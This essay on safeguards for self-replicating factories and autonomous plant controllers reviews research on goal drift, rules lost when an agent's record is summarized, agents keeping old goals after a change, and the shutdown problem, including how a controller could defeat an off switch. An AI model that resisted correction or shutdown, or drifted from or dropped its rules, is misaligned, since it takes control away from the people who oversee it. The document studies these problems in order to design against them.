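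Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, makes the counter a physical object. He takes the idea from telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides and stop normal human cells after about 50 divisions. His machines would store their instructions in magnetic cores, tiny rings that each hold one bit, like those in the Apollo guidance computer. A tail of blank cores would be attached to this memory, with one core for each generation allowed. Copying takes four steps:

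1. The machine removes one core from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring it may build in this generation, normally two.
3. The machine builds a blank memory for the offspring, with the same shortened tail.
4. It copies its instructions into the new memory.

The parent and its offspring each have to lose a core, because the parent survives and could otherwise go on copying forever. If each machine builds *r* offspring per generation, there are (1 + r)ⁱ machines after *i* generations. With two offspring and a tail of 13 cores, the total is 3¹³, or about 1.6 million.

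The weak point is the second counter. A machine that builds one offspring per generation can rely on the tail alone, but one that builds two must give both the same tail length, and it needs the second counter to stop it before it builds a third. If that counter jams, the machine can keep building. Ellery compares this failure to cancer and concludes that the design needs several layers of protection. The last layer is a computer virus stored in each machine. If the machine starts a third offspring, the virus activates and overwrites the machine's neural networks with settings that make them useless.

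According to *Cellular replication limits in the Luria-Delbrück mutation model* (2015), essentially all human cancers acquire some way of maintaining their telomeres, and about 90% use telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens them. Similarly, a factory that can make all its own parts can make new magnetic cores, so the tail limits copying only as long as the controller never adds cores to it.

The cores are also bulky. At the density Ellery gives, about a million bits per cubic metre, the 272 billion bits describing NASA's lunar factory would fill a cube 65 metres on each side. His design therefore suits a much simpler machine. Designers could keep the instructions in modern memory and use cores only for the tail, but then a faulty machine might copy the instructions without touching the tail.

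Like NASA's counter, the tail works without any contact with people, which can be a drawback in a resilience plan. A plant that builds its own replacement also uses up a core, and once the tail is gone, the plant can't replace itself again, however badly people need it.

### Crowding rules and predators

The NASA team thought large factories would be fairly easy to control because each has a central power supply that people could cut remotely. They worried more about self-copying machines weighing between about 100 kilograms and 10 tons, which could become too numerous to manage one by one. They borrowed ideas from ecology for controlling these machines.

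One idea is that a machine could stop copying, shut down or report to a central site for dismantling when it detects too many others nearby. The team also mentioned duels and cannibalism. Such a rule needs sensors that can reliably count neighbours, but no contact with people. Its main flaw is that it limits the density of machines but not their total number. A rule of one machine per square kilometre would still allow about 38 million on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which a war has left people unable to get a message to a network of automatic factories. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but the network has no overall limit and goes on consuming the planet's minerals.

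The other idea is to build predators, machines that take apart surplus copies and store the parts. Some would attack only one type of machine, while others could dismantle any foreign machine they found. The team argued that a steadily growing supply of predators could control a doubling population, provided that destroying a machine was much quicker than building one.

That is true only if the predators start early enough. Suppose 100 predators each dismantle one machine a week, or 5,200 a year in total. They can hold a population that doubles yearly steady at about 7,500 machines. They will eventually eliminate a smaller population, but a larger one will outgrow them unless people add predators faster than it grows. A population that starts with one machine would pass 7,500 in its thirteenth year.

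Predator machines could work without human contact, but they would be a second fleet of unsupervised machines. The team acknowledged that the predators would also need careful control. In a region that depends on one waterworks, a predator that misidentified its target could do more harm than the surplus machines.

### Instructions and ingredients from outside

A machine limited by a counter or crowding rule still has everything it needs to make another. Ralph Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, described in *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing* (1995), keeps the plans in one central computer, which sends step-by-step instructions to many simple constructors. The idea comes from research on molecular manufacturing, which would build products molecule by molecule. Freitas and Merkle quote a description of the constructors as "gutless wonders" that can barely follow an order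 to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Because a constructor can't do anything on its own, Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe", particularly if the computer is a large machine under people's direct control.

The broadcast architecture needs a working link and a trustworthy computer at the other end. It fails if someone takes over the computer or if the constructors build another transmitter with its own copy of the plans. If the link goes down, copying stops at once, but so does everything else the constructors do. If a power station's repair robots depended on broadcast instructions from a control centre, the station would lose the robots just when the engineers there fell ill.

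Moving the computer to the station would keep the repairs going, but the site would then hold the full plans again. The 1980 study considered a compromise in which a computer on site handled routine work and people kept higher-level control. Under a resilience plan, the site could similarly store the repair instructions, and people would send the instructions for a complete copy only when they wanted one. The separation would be imperfect, since the instructions for making every spare part include most of what is needed to build a second plant.

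Designers can also limit copying by withholding an ingredient the machines need. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose lunar machines that depend on salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt, the machines could not make magnets for their motors or renew the chemicals that extract their metals. People could also withhold tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would come from a central store near the lunar south pole. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. They also warn that central stores would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew.

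If contact with Earth broke off, the salt shipments would stop too, and the machines could build only as many copies as their stocks allowed. A fixed number of machines that recycled their salt well might keep running for a long time. Withholding an ingredient could therefore stop growth without stopping repair, which is hard to do with broadcast instructions. But a resilience plan calls for large stores, and every extra ton of salt allows more copies.

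The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, included both approaches in guidelines it completed in 2000. According to Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, the guidelines also suggest giving machines a termination date. A built-in date works without human contact, but it could shut down a waterworks during a disaster that lasts longer than the designers expected.

### What a second limit changes

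Even a very reliable counter may fail somewhere if there are enough copies. One factory that doubles for 20 generations makes 1,048,575 copies. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a broken counter, the expected number of broken counters is about one, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,048,575 ≈ 65%

If each factory also needs an imported ingredient, and this second limit fails independently in one copy out of 1,000, both limits fail together in one copy out of a billion. The chance of a runaway factory anywhere then drops to about 0.1%. If the second limit were as reliable as the counter, the chance would be about one in a million. Adding even a mediocre second limit therefore reduces the risk far more than modestly improving the first.

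The result depends on the limits being independent. Suppose both rely on the same memory unit, and one unit in 100 million has a defect that disables both. The chance of a runaway rises to about 1%, 10,000 times higher than with two equally good independent limits. A counter and an import rule may be listed as two separate limits, but if they run on the same controller, a single fault may disable both.

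Half of the copies are made in the last generation, so a failure is most likely to appear late, when the other factories are about to stop. Growth would then restart from the one faulty factory. If the number doubled yearly and the copies inherited the fault, there would be 32 factories after five years and about a million after 20. People who could still inspect the sites would have time to find them, but an isolated plant might have nobody to inspect it.

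*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) takes a more relaxed view, in response to Carl Sagan and William Newman's argument that self-replicating probes could spread across the galaxy as a kind of technological cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, which the paper describes as modest compared with the number of cell divisions in living things, and computers already copy data with almost no uncorrected errors. But to keep the chance of even one failure among 100 billion copies to 1%, the chance of failure per copy would have to be no more than one in 10 trillion. Computer memory may approach that level, but no one has shown that a mechanical counter in a lunar factory could.

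### Would growth stop by itself?

The fear that machines will copy themselves and consume everything around them is called "grey goo". Eric Drexler coined the term in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which describes microscopic machines escaping from a laboratory and spreading faster than bacteria. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that he later wished he had never used the term. Ellery told the site that he wasn't convinced the scenario was realistic, because machines could spread only as far as resources allowed.

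Factories on the Moon would not soon run out of sunlight or soil. After 20 doublings, NASA's 120-metre factories would cover about 12,000 square kilometres, or 0.03% of the surface, and would have processed 4.7 billion tons of soil. Covering the whole Moon would take almost 12 more doublings. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers still higher limits, including the total output of the Sun, but these are much too high to protect anyone. Imported parts would run short far sooner, so the gaps in closure, though frustrating for designers, are also the strongest natural limit on growth.

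MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that Earth's resources would allow a great deal of growth. They calculate that solar panels covering 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times the energy people use now. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits, but the continental crust contains 132 trillion tons. Most of that copper is spread very thinly, so to make up the shortfall from average rock, the factories would have to process more than 200 trillion tons of rock. They also mention heat as a problem, since fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by about 25 °C.

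Their comparison with living things is less convincing. They point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, which suggests that complex machines might one day multiply as quickly. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms made. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) distinguishes organisms limited by how fast they can build molecules from those limited by how fast they can obtain energy. Bacteria living on rock in the deep-sea crust are thought to take a year or more to double. A factory that starts from raw ore may have more in common with these bacteria than with fruit flies, although it could get its energy from sunlight.

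Building a self-copying machine may be the hardest part. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) presents a design that assembles itself from standard blocks, and names jamming as one of the biggest problems. Using fewer kinds of block would simplify the machinery, but the design needs at least eight kinds, or 16 without special tricks. These difficulties are a good reason to doubt that runaway copying is close, but they are no safeguard for a resilience plan based on self-copying factories, because the plan works only if engineers have already overcome them.

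### Repair without copying

Many resilience plans could avoid most of this risk by not using copying. The region in the pandemic case needs its existing power station and waterworks to keep running. Their robots must replace pumps, bearings and circuit boards, but they don't have to build a second station. If the number of plants is fixed, a fault can still ruin a plant or harm the people who depend on it, but it can't be copied into new plants.

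A plant that could make and assemble all its own parts would still be physically able to copy itself. Designers could reduce the danger by leaving out something that only a new plant needs, such as the machines that prepare a site, or by having one central factory make all the robots. Ellery and Eiben discuss central production as the strictest option, which gives up exponential growth so that people can stop production at a single place.

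Some plans would still need limited growth, for example to replace a region's power stations lost in a war. Going from one station to 16 takes four doublings. With the same counter, which has a one-in-a-million chance of failing for each copy, the chance of a failure among the 15 new stations is about 15 in a million. People could also inspect every new station before allowing it to build another.

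## Keeping goals and instructions unchanged

A region could have as many waterworks as it planned and still run short of safe water if the plants stopped doing what people built them for. This can happen in three ways. Machines can make errors when they copy their instructions. If the copies differ, those that multiply fastest can outnumber the rest, whatever work they do. And a controller that learns or receives updates can change even if the plant never copies anything. Engineers can already prevent nearly all copying errors, and selection takes many generations, so the main risk for a single waterworks left alone for a year is the controller.

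### Copying from a description

The mathematician John von Neumann began to work out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his view that below a certain size machines can build only simpler machines, while above it their descendants can become more complex. One obstacle seemed to be the plan. A machine that contained a complete plan of itself would need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways:

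1. The machine reads the description as instructions and builds the body of a new machine.
2. It copies the description, without interpreting it, into the new machine's empty memory.
3. It switches the new machine on.

The description has to cover only the body, because the second step copies the description itself. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy for their offspring.

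Under this arrangement, a bad bearing fitted in a new factory affects only that factory, but an error in copying the description passes to all later copies in that line. NASA's 1980 team also considered machines that would copy themselves by inspecting their own parts, but these would pass on their wear and damage, along with any changes they had made to themselves. The team thought a stored description was the better basis for real machines. Inspection would still be useful for repair, since a machine could compare its present state with the description and correct the differences.

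Suppose the chance of miscopying any one bit is μ, the description has L bits, and errors are independent. The chance of a perfect copy is:

(1 − μ)^L ≈ e^(−μL)

A copy of 10 billion bits has a 99% chance of being perfect if the error rate is one in a trillion. If each factory copies from the one before, a line of 20 copies has about an 82% chance of still being perfect. Ellery and Eiben take the same formula from genetics and put the error rate that space systems routinely achieve at one in a billion. At that rate, each copy would contain ten errors on average, and only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect.

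Simple redundancy greatly reduces this risk. If a factory stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two copies have it wrong, which has a probability of about 3μ². Even with μ at one in a billion, the chance of any error in the whole description falls to about one in 33 million. Ellery and Eiben consider plain repetition inefficient and describe codes that add check bits instead. One code in a spacecraft standard adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols and can repair up to 16 damaged symbols. For self-copying machines, Ellery and Eiben would combine several layers of such codes with about five copies of the description.

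Checksums and digital signatures, both standard in computing, offer further protection. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, which the receiving machine recalculates to detect any changes. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. People keep a secret key for signing, and the factory holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. If every factory builds from a signed master copy instead of its parent's working copy, errors in the description don't accumulate from one generation of factories to the next.

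A valid signature proves only that the file is the one people approved. If they approved the wrong chlorine limit, every plant will copy that limit. The check also doesn't cover anything outside the file, such as a gauge that reads low or anything the controller has learned since installation. The check also depends on the equipment that performs it, and a plant that can rebuild its own computers could build one that skips the check, even if only through a fault.

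### When copies compete

The NASA team described how a general-purpose constructor could build any number of machines that can't reproduce. But if it built even one duplicate of itself that also had the instructions for making duplicates, that type could multiply explosively and would tend to displace all the others. Similarly, among factories that can all copy themselves, those that spend less time on their assigned work have more time for copying, so they would gradually come to dominate.

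Suppose lunar factories spend half their capacity on solar cells and half on new factories, and their number grows by 50% per generation. A faulty variant spends 65% on new factories, so its number grows by 65%. That multiplies it by 1.65 instead of 1.5, which is 10% faster, while each variant makes 30% fewer solar cells. If one factory in a million is a variant at the start, the variants will match the originals after:

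ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145 generations

After 20 generations, they would still be only about seven in a million. The population couldn't keep growing for 145 generations, because a million factories of NASA's size, increasing in number by 50% per generation, would cover the Moon in about 20. After that, selection could continue only as new factories replaced worn-out ones. If each factory lasted 20 years, 145 rounds of replacement would take 2,900 years.

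Variants with larger advantages spread much faster. If a variant doubled in number relative to the originals each generation, it would match them in about 20 generations. A variant whose generation counter failed would have no competition once the others had stopped copying. But selection needs a population in which some members can multiply faster than others, so it has almost no effect when one waterworks builds a single replacement for itself.

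Some researchers would nevertheless like machines to evolve, so that they could adapt to conditions their designers didn't foresee. Ellery and Eiben discuss EvoSphere, a system in which robots' designs recombine freely but all the robots are built in a single central facility that people can close. New robots first learn to use their bodies in a nursery, and only those that do their job well may reproduce. Ellery and Eiben also mention a planetary rover whose chassis evolved in a computer model that scored each design by how strongly it could pull. A scoring rule like that might steer evolution towards useful work.

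Ellery and Eiben argue against letting the machines evolve because people could lose control of how many there are and what they turn into. Failed variants would also waste materials unless other machines recycled them. Nobody has shown how to build a dependable scoring rule into machines that copy themselves in the field, although scoring a rover in a computer model is relatively easy. Ellery and Eiben doubt that full control is possible, and argue that "partial control is no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. They therefore favour suppressing evolution with error correction, although they accept that this may only slow it down.

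They also raise the possibility of designing the instructions so that any change stops the machine from reproducing. Signed masters come close to this, because a factory that checks signatures would not build from an altered file. For a resilience plan, preventing changes seems better than allowing evolution. A waterworks has a known job and few generations in which to improve at it, so evolution would bring too little benefit to justify the loss of control.

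### Agents on long tasks

Ellery and Eiben would also fix the settings of the machines' neural networks before use so that the machines can't learn. They admit that this is a problem for hand-built circuits, which vary slightly and need some adjustment after manufacture. An isolated plant would face a similar problem for longer, because its pumps wear and its river changes with the seasons. A controller that can't adjust to these changes will gradually do a worse job, but one that can may adjust in the wrong direction.

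Retraining the controller on its own records would be risky. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that successive models trained on earlier models' output lose variety. A waterworks' instruments provide some outside feedback by measuring whether the water is clean, but this helps only while the instruments are accurate.

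A controller's behaviour can also change without retraining. Most evidence of this comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent gradually moves away from the goal in its instructions.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the instructions told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails and news articles pushed it towards profit instead, but none contained a direct order to change its goal. Another version reversed the two goals. The drift score measures how much the share of the budget invested in the right stocks fell compared with an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

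When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to cut emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep stocks that conflicted with their goal than to buy more of them.

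To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and the agent drifted much less. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. They consider this suggestive evidence that agents imitate their own past behaviour. If so, a controller that has spent six months saving fuel might keep saving it after its instructions call for full output.

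Those models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In one version, the new models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they ordered an emergency room queue, so the task makes a large difference. The risk for a plant is that a replacement controller reads its predecessor's log and treats old mistakes as normal practice.

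A model's training also affects which instructions it abandons. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a standing rule, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It largely kept to rules that favoured security. The other two models seldom broke the efficiency rule, though one, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted from a rule protecting privacy.

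That could matter in a disaster, when people may have to give orders that sound unsafe. Engineers might tell the controller at a waterworks to run the last working pump beyond its usual vibration limit because there would otherwise be no water. A controller trained to be cautious could obey at first, then abandon the order as warnings accumulated.

More recent models mostly stay on task during long runs when nobody argues with them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built computer games from scratch in runs averaging about 1,000 model calls. A language model reviewed samples from the logs and judged that 96% to 100% of the operations still served the task, with no decline towards the end. In most of the few lapses, agents departed from instructions about how to work, for example by starting to write code when told only to plan.

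Real customers are harder to deal with. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a Claude agent, made by the AI company Anthropic, ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give things away. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish and eventually went broke. People who depended on an isolated waterworks would also send it requests, many of them urgent and some impossible to check.

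### Rules that drop out of the record

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record grows too long, its software usually has the model summarize it, deletes the original and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules against cheating in a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, the tenth nearly two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule was unlikely to return. Errors accumulate in the same way when each factory's description is copied from its parent, but at a far lower rate.

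Summaries are especially likely to drop prohibitions. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can tell from its files what it is building, but the files may not show what it must not do. A water plant's controller might likewise keep its target of 40 million litres a day but lose the instruction never to draw from the contaminated eastern well.

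Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after their record is summarized. Seven models never broke the rule when they had the full record, but broke it in 30% of cases after one summary. A closer check of five of the models found no violations when the summary kept the rule, and violations in 38% of cases when it didn't. Summarizing increased violations of local rules, such as a spending limit, far more than violations of general prohibitions learned in training. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly found that agents stayed within their limits whenever the summary included them, but exceeded them in 87% of cases when it left them out.

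Forgetting doesn't explain all rule-breaking, since cheating in Salle and colleagues' runs began before the first summary. But where a missing rule is the cause, a short reminder can fix the problem. Chen's software put the rule back after every summary, using about 47 tokens (a few dozen words), and violations returned to zero.

The benefit would be much larger over a year. Suppose a controller summarises its record once a day, and each summary has a 1% chance of permanently losing a particular rule. The rule then has less than a 3% chance (0.99^365) of surviving the year. If the software restores the rule from a signed master every day, no loss lasts longer than a day.

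### How much of this applies to a plant

None of these experiments involved an industrial plant, and the longest lasted three weeks. Most plants use fixed control programs, which don't summarise their records or respond to persuasion. Such a program can still fail in its purpose if an instrument drifts. For example, it might hold the chlorine reading at the right level but deliver the wrong dose because the gauge is faulty.

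The experiments are more relevant to a plant where a language model decides how to handle unexpected faults, as a plant without staff may need it to. Over a year, the model would read thousands of fault reports and messages and would probably have to summarise them many times. But the trading experiments offered two opposing goals and a clear right answer, while most decisions at a plant involve compromises. Nobody has measured how quickly a controller would drift from its original goals under those conditions.

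Drift would also be difficult to recognise. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no accepted criterion for identifying drift or distinguishing it from sensible adaptation. If a waterworks cuts off one district for a week, it may be protecting a failing pump or neglecting the district. However, people can at least measure what a plant produces. Separate meters could show whether the water was clean and how much reached each district, even if nobody could tell what goal the controller was following.

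### Goals that resist correction

A controller that reliably kept its goal could create the opposite problem. Suppose it chooses whatever action it predicts will deliver the most water. Engineers learn that the river is contaminated and want to change the goal to supplying less but cleaner water. The controller can predict that it will deliver less water after the change, which is a worse outcome under its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent or delay the change.

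This argument applies to almost any goal, and it becomes more serious as the controller gets better at planning. It doesn't assume that the controller has a survival instinct or is hostile towards people. The same tendency would make the plant more stable, because the controller would also have a reason to repair its memory, resist persuasion and restore lost rules. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct. They add that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous than they could be, because agents can't stick to a goal for long.

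Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models accept changes to their goals. Arike and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although nobody had told them to. In a simpler test, Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's goal after 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched. The models that didn't switch may have ignored the new goal deliberately, failed to notice it, or imitated their own earlier behaviour. If they were imitating themselves, the habit that causes drift can also make an agent slow to accept a correction.

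The argument applies only to a controller that plans ahead, knows a change is coming and considers what will happen afterwards. A conventional control program does none of these things. Designers could make correction part of the goal, for example by telling a controller to supply water as the authorised engineers currently direct. If it protected that goal, it would protect the engineers' power to change its orders. But it would need a reliable way to identify them, and during a disaster they might be dead or out of contact. Planners could reduce this problem by giving signing keys to several people in different places and naming their successors in advance.

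### Rules built into the hardware

Designers could instead put the most important rules where the controller can't rewrite them, in permanent memory or in the wiring. Persuading or retraining the controller would then not change the rules themselves. Chen's results give this some support. Summaries did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the summarising software did not change.

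The NASA team's account of self-copying machines gives several reasons to doubt that such rules would last. To repair itself, a machine must be able to inspect its parts, compare them with a description and replace those that differ. Its parts include the circuit that holds a rule. Hiding the circuit might not protect it. The study describes theoretical work showing that a machine could work out a hidden part's structure from what the part does.

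A machine that builds from descriptions could build a successor without the rule. The team observed that such a machine can follow instructions without knowing what they will produce. An error in the description might leave the rule out, or a repair program might remove the circuit after wrongly identifying it as a fault.

Even if a rule is permanently wired in, designers still have to decide what it should be, and they can't foresee every disturbance. They can wire in a maximum chlorine level, but that won't protect anyone from a poison they didn't think of. If they wire in a general goal such as "keep the water safe", the controller has to interpret it, and its interpretation of the fixed wording can change. A precise rule may also be wrong in a disaster. For example, a ban on pumping when the river is low could leave a town with no water.

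Hard-wired rules are therefore best for a few narrow limits that people are unlikely to need to change, such as the highest safe pressure in a pipe. The plant could keep spare sealed units that enforce these limits, but not the equipment to make or alter them. This is one case where incomplete closure is useful. The plant could still bypass a unit, so other equipment would have to be designed not to run without one. Broader goals need to stay in a form that people can revise, protected by signatures and restored regularly from the master copy.

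## Whether the controller accepts shutdown

If a controller's goal has drifted, people may have to stop the controller before they can correct it. NASA's 1980 team worried that this might not always be possible and called it the "unpluggability problem". A machine built to survive alone might learn to stop people from unplugging it, much as people learn to defend themselves. The team observed that many people take comfort in thinking they can always pull the plug.

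### Four abilities

The team asked whether designers could build an off switch into a machine that the machine could never get round, either by reprogramming itself or by rebuilding itself. They reached no firm answer, so they turned the question around and asked what the simplest machine would be that could find and disable such a switch. They concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

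1. It can form new concepts, such as the idea that one of its parts exists to switch it off.
2. It can inspect itself.
3. It can write its own programs.
4. It can rebuild or rewire itself, which matters most if the switch is a physical device.

A machine missing any one of these probably couldn't work out how to prevent its own shutdown. The team left open whether a machine with all four could always do so.

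The fixed control programs in most plants have none of these abilities. Current AI models have each of them at least partly. They write software well, and in experiments they have worked out from the files available to them what was about to switch them off. They can read the programs and settings they run on, but have little access to the workings of their own trained networks. They can't rewire anything without a body, but a plant that repairs itself would give its controller robots, tools, spare parts and a description of every component, including the off switch.

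A self-sufficient plant needs self-inspection and rebuilding for repairs, and some concept formation to deal with unforeseen faults. Programming is the easiest of the four abilities to restrict, since the plant could accept only signed control software, though a controller with robots might eventually get round that check too. Switches outside the controller's reach are a further safeguard, but people would rely on them less if the controller accepted shutdown.

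### Why a task gives a reason to keep running

The argument that a controller may resist a change of goal also applies to shutdown, because almost any task goes better if the agent doing it keeps running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Thornley, a philosopher, proves three theorems that make the argument precise. "Prefers" in these theorems means only that the agent acts as if it wanted one outcome more than another. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose a waterworks controller values running at 100 and being stopped at 40. It expects the operators to press the button with probability 0.3, or 0.1 if it interferes:

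Leave the button alone: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82

Interfere: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94

A controller that values running more highly than being stopped therefore interferes with its shutdown button. If it valued being stopped more highly, it would try to provoke a shutdown, which would also be bad for people who need water. The first theorem shows that any agent meeting six conditions behaves like this. Most of the conditions are basic consistency requirements, such as favouring better odds of a better outcome. The conditions also require that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

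Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that gathers facts, in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a long one. It finds between zero and five facts in either case, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button. This result assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or counts them as exactly equal.

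According to the third theorem, an agent that will give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is awkward for resilience plans, because they need a patient controller to make 120 days of catalyst last until help arrives.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this kind of reasoning needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. An agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on might serve one goal and harm another, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. A controller might likewise prefer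 to keep running unless someone tells it to stop.

Thornley had considered a similar approach, training agents to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts that developers could ever be confident that the dislike was broad and strong enough, because they can't yet predict AI systems' behaviour well and "button manipulation" is a complicated idea. Cutting the cable to a stop button clearly counts. It is less clear whether a controller is manipulating the button if it schedules maintenance on that cable for the week of a planned shutdown, or leaves out of its report the fault that would have made engineers press the button.

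### Designs that would allow shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem. As Thorstad summarises its definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Most later work concentrates on the first requirement, but repair and preservation would matter just as much at an isolated plant. During a year without staff, the stop circuit would corrode like the other equipment, and the controller would decide how urgently to fix it.

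Soares and colleagues proved that agents which maximise expected value often have an incentive to cause or prevent a press of the button. They also examined a remedy by Stuart Armstrong, which corrects the agent's score so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. In the waterworks example, a shutdown would bring a bonus of 60, and the controller would gain nothing by interfering. They found several faults in this approach, including one that would matter at a plant, which is that the controller also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. If repairing the stop circuit used up a scarce relay, the controller would have a reason not to repair it.

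In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn from rewards. If operators stop a robot whenever it goes near a river bank, it earns less there and may learn to avoid the bank, or even the operators. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods don't have this problem in the long run. One of them, Q-learning, rates each action by the best thing the agent could do next, so an interruption doesn't lower the rating. Another common method, Sarsa, does learn from interruptions, but a small change corrects this. The proofs require that the agent keeps getting enough uninterrupted practice to explore, and they describe its behaviour after unlimited learning, which may differ greatly from its behaviour in the first year. They also cover only what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model can learn about the stop button by reading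 the plant's manual before anyone has pressed it.

Thornley himself proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Someone exactly indifferent between two jobs would take whichever one added £100 a year. But many people who can't choose between two very different careers still can't choose after one employer adds £100. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and he wants agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths. The controller would prefer delivering 40 million litres to 30 million if it ran for a month either way, but it would have no preference between running for a month and running for a year. Using up a spare pump to delay a shutdown would then leave the controller worse off at every length of run, with no benefit in return.

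*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proves that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length, given some further conditions, ignores how likely each length is when it decides what to do. Researchers have begun trying to train simple agents and language models to behave this way. For a plant, the definition of shutdown would have to be narrow. If it covered power failures as well as operators' orders, the controller would have no reason to replace its own worn-out power supply.

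### The off-switch game at an isolated plant

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models an agent whose only aim is to serve a person's interests, but which isn't certain what those are. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the agent can infer from being stopped that the action would have done harm. The paper proves that deferring to such a person is never worse for the agent than acting or switching itself off, and is better if the agent thinks the person might decide either way.

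Suppose the waterworks controller is considering whether to draw on a reserve well. It gives this a probability of 0.8 of being worth +10 and a probability of 0.2 of being worth −20, because the well may be contaminated. An informed engineer would allow it in the first case and stop it in the second:

Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Defer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

At an isolated plant, the engineer may not answer. Let *a* be the probability that someone does. If silence means stop, deferring is worth 8*a*, so it beats acting only when *a* is above one half. If silence means proceed, deferring is worth:

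8a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + 4a

This is never less than 4, so the controller always has a reason to ask. The rule for what it does when nobody replies therefore also affects whether it consults people at all. However, letting the controller proceed without a reply doesn't make the well any safer, because one in five of the unanswered proposals would still do harm.

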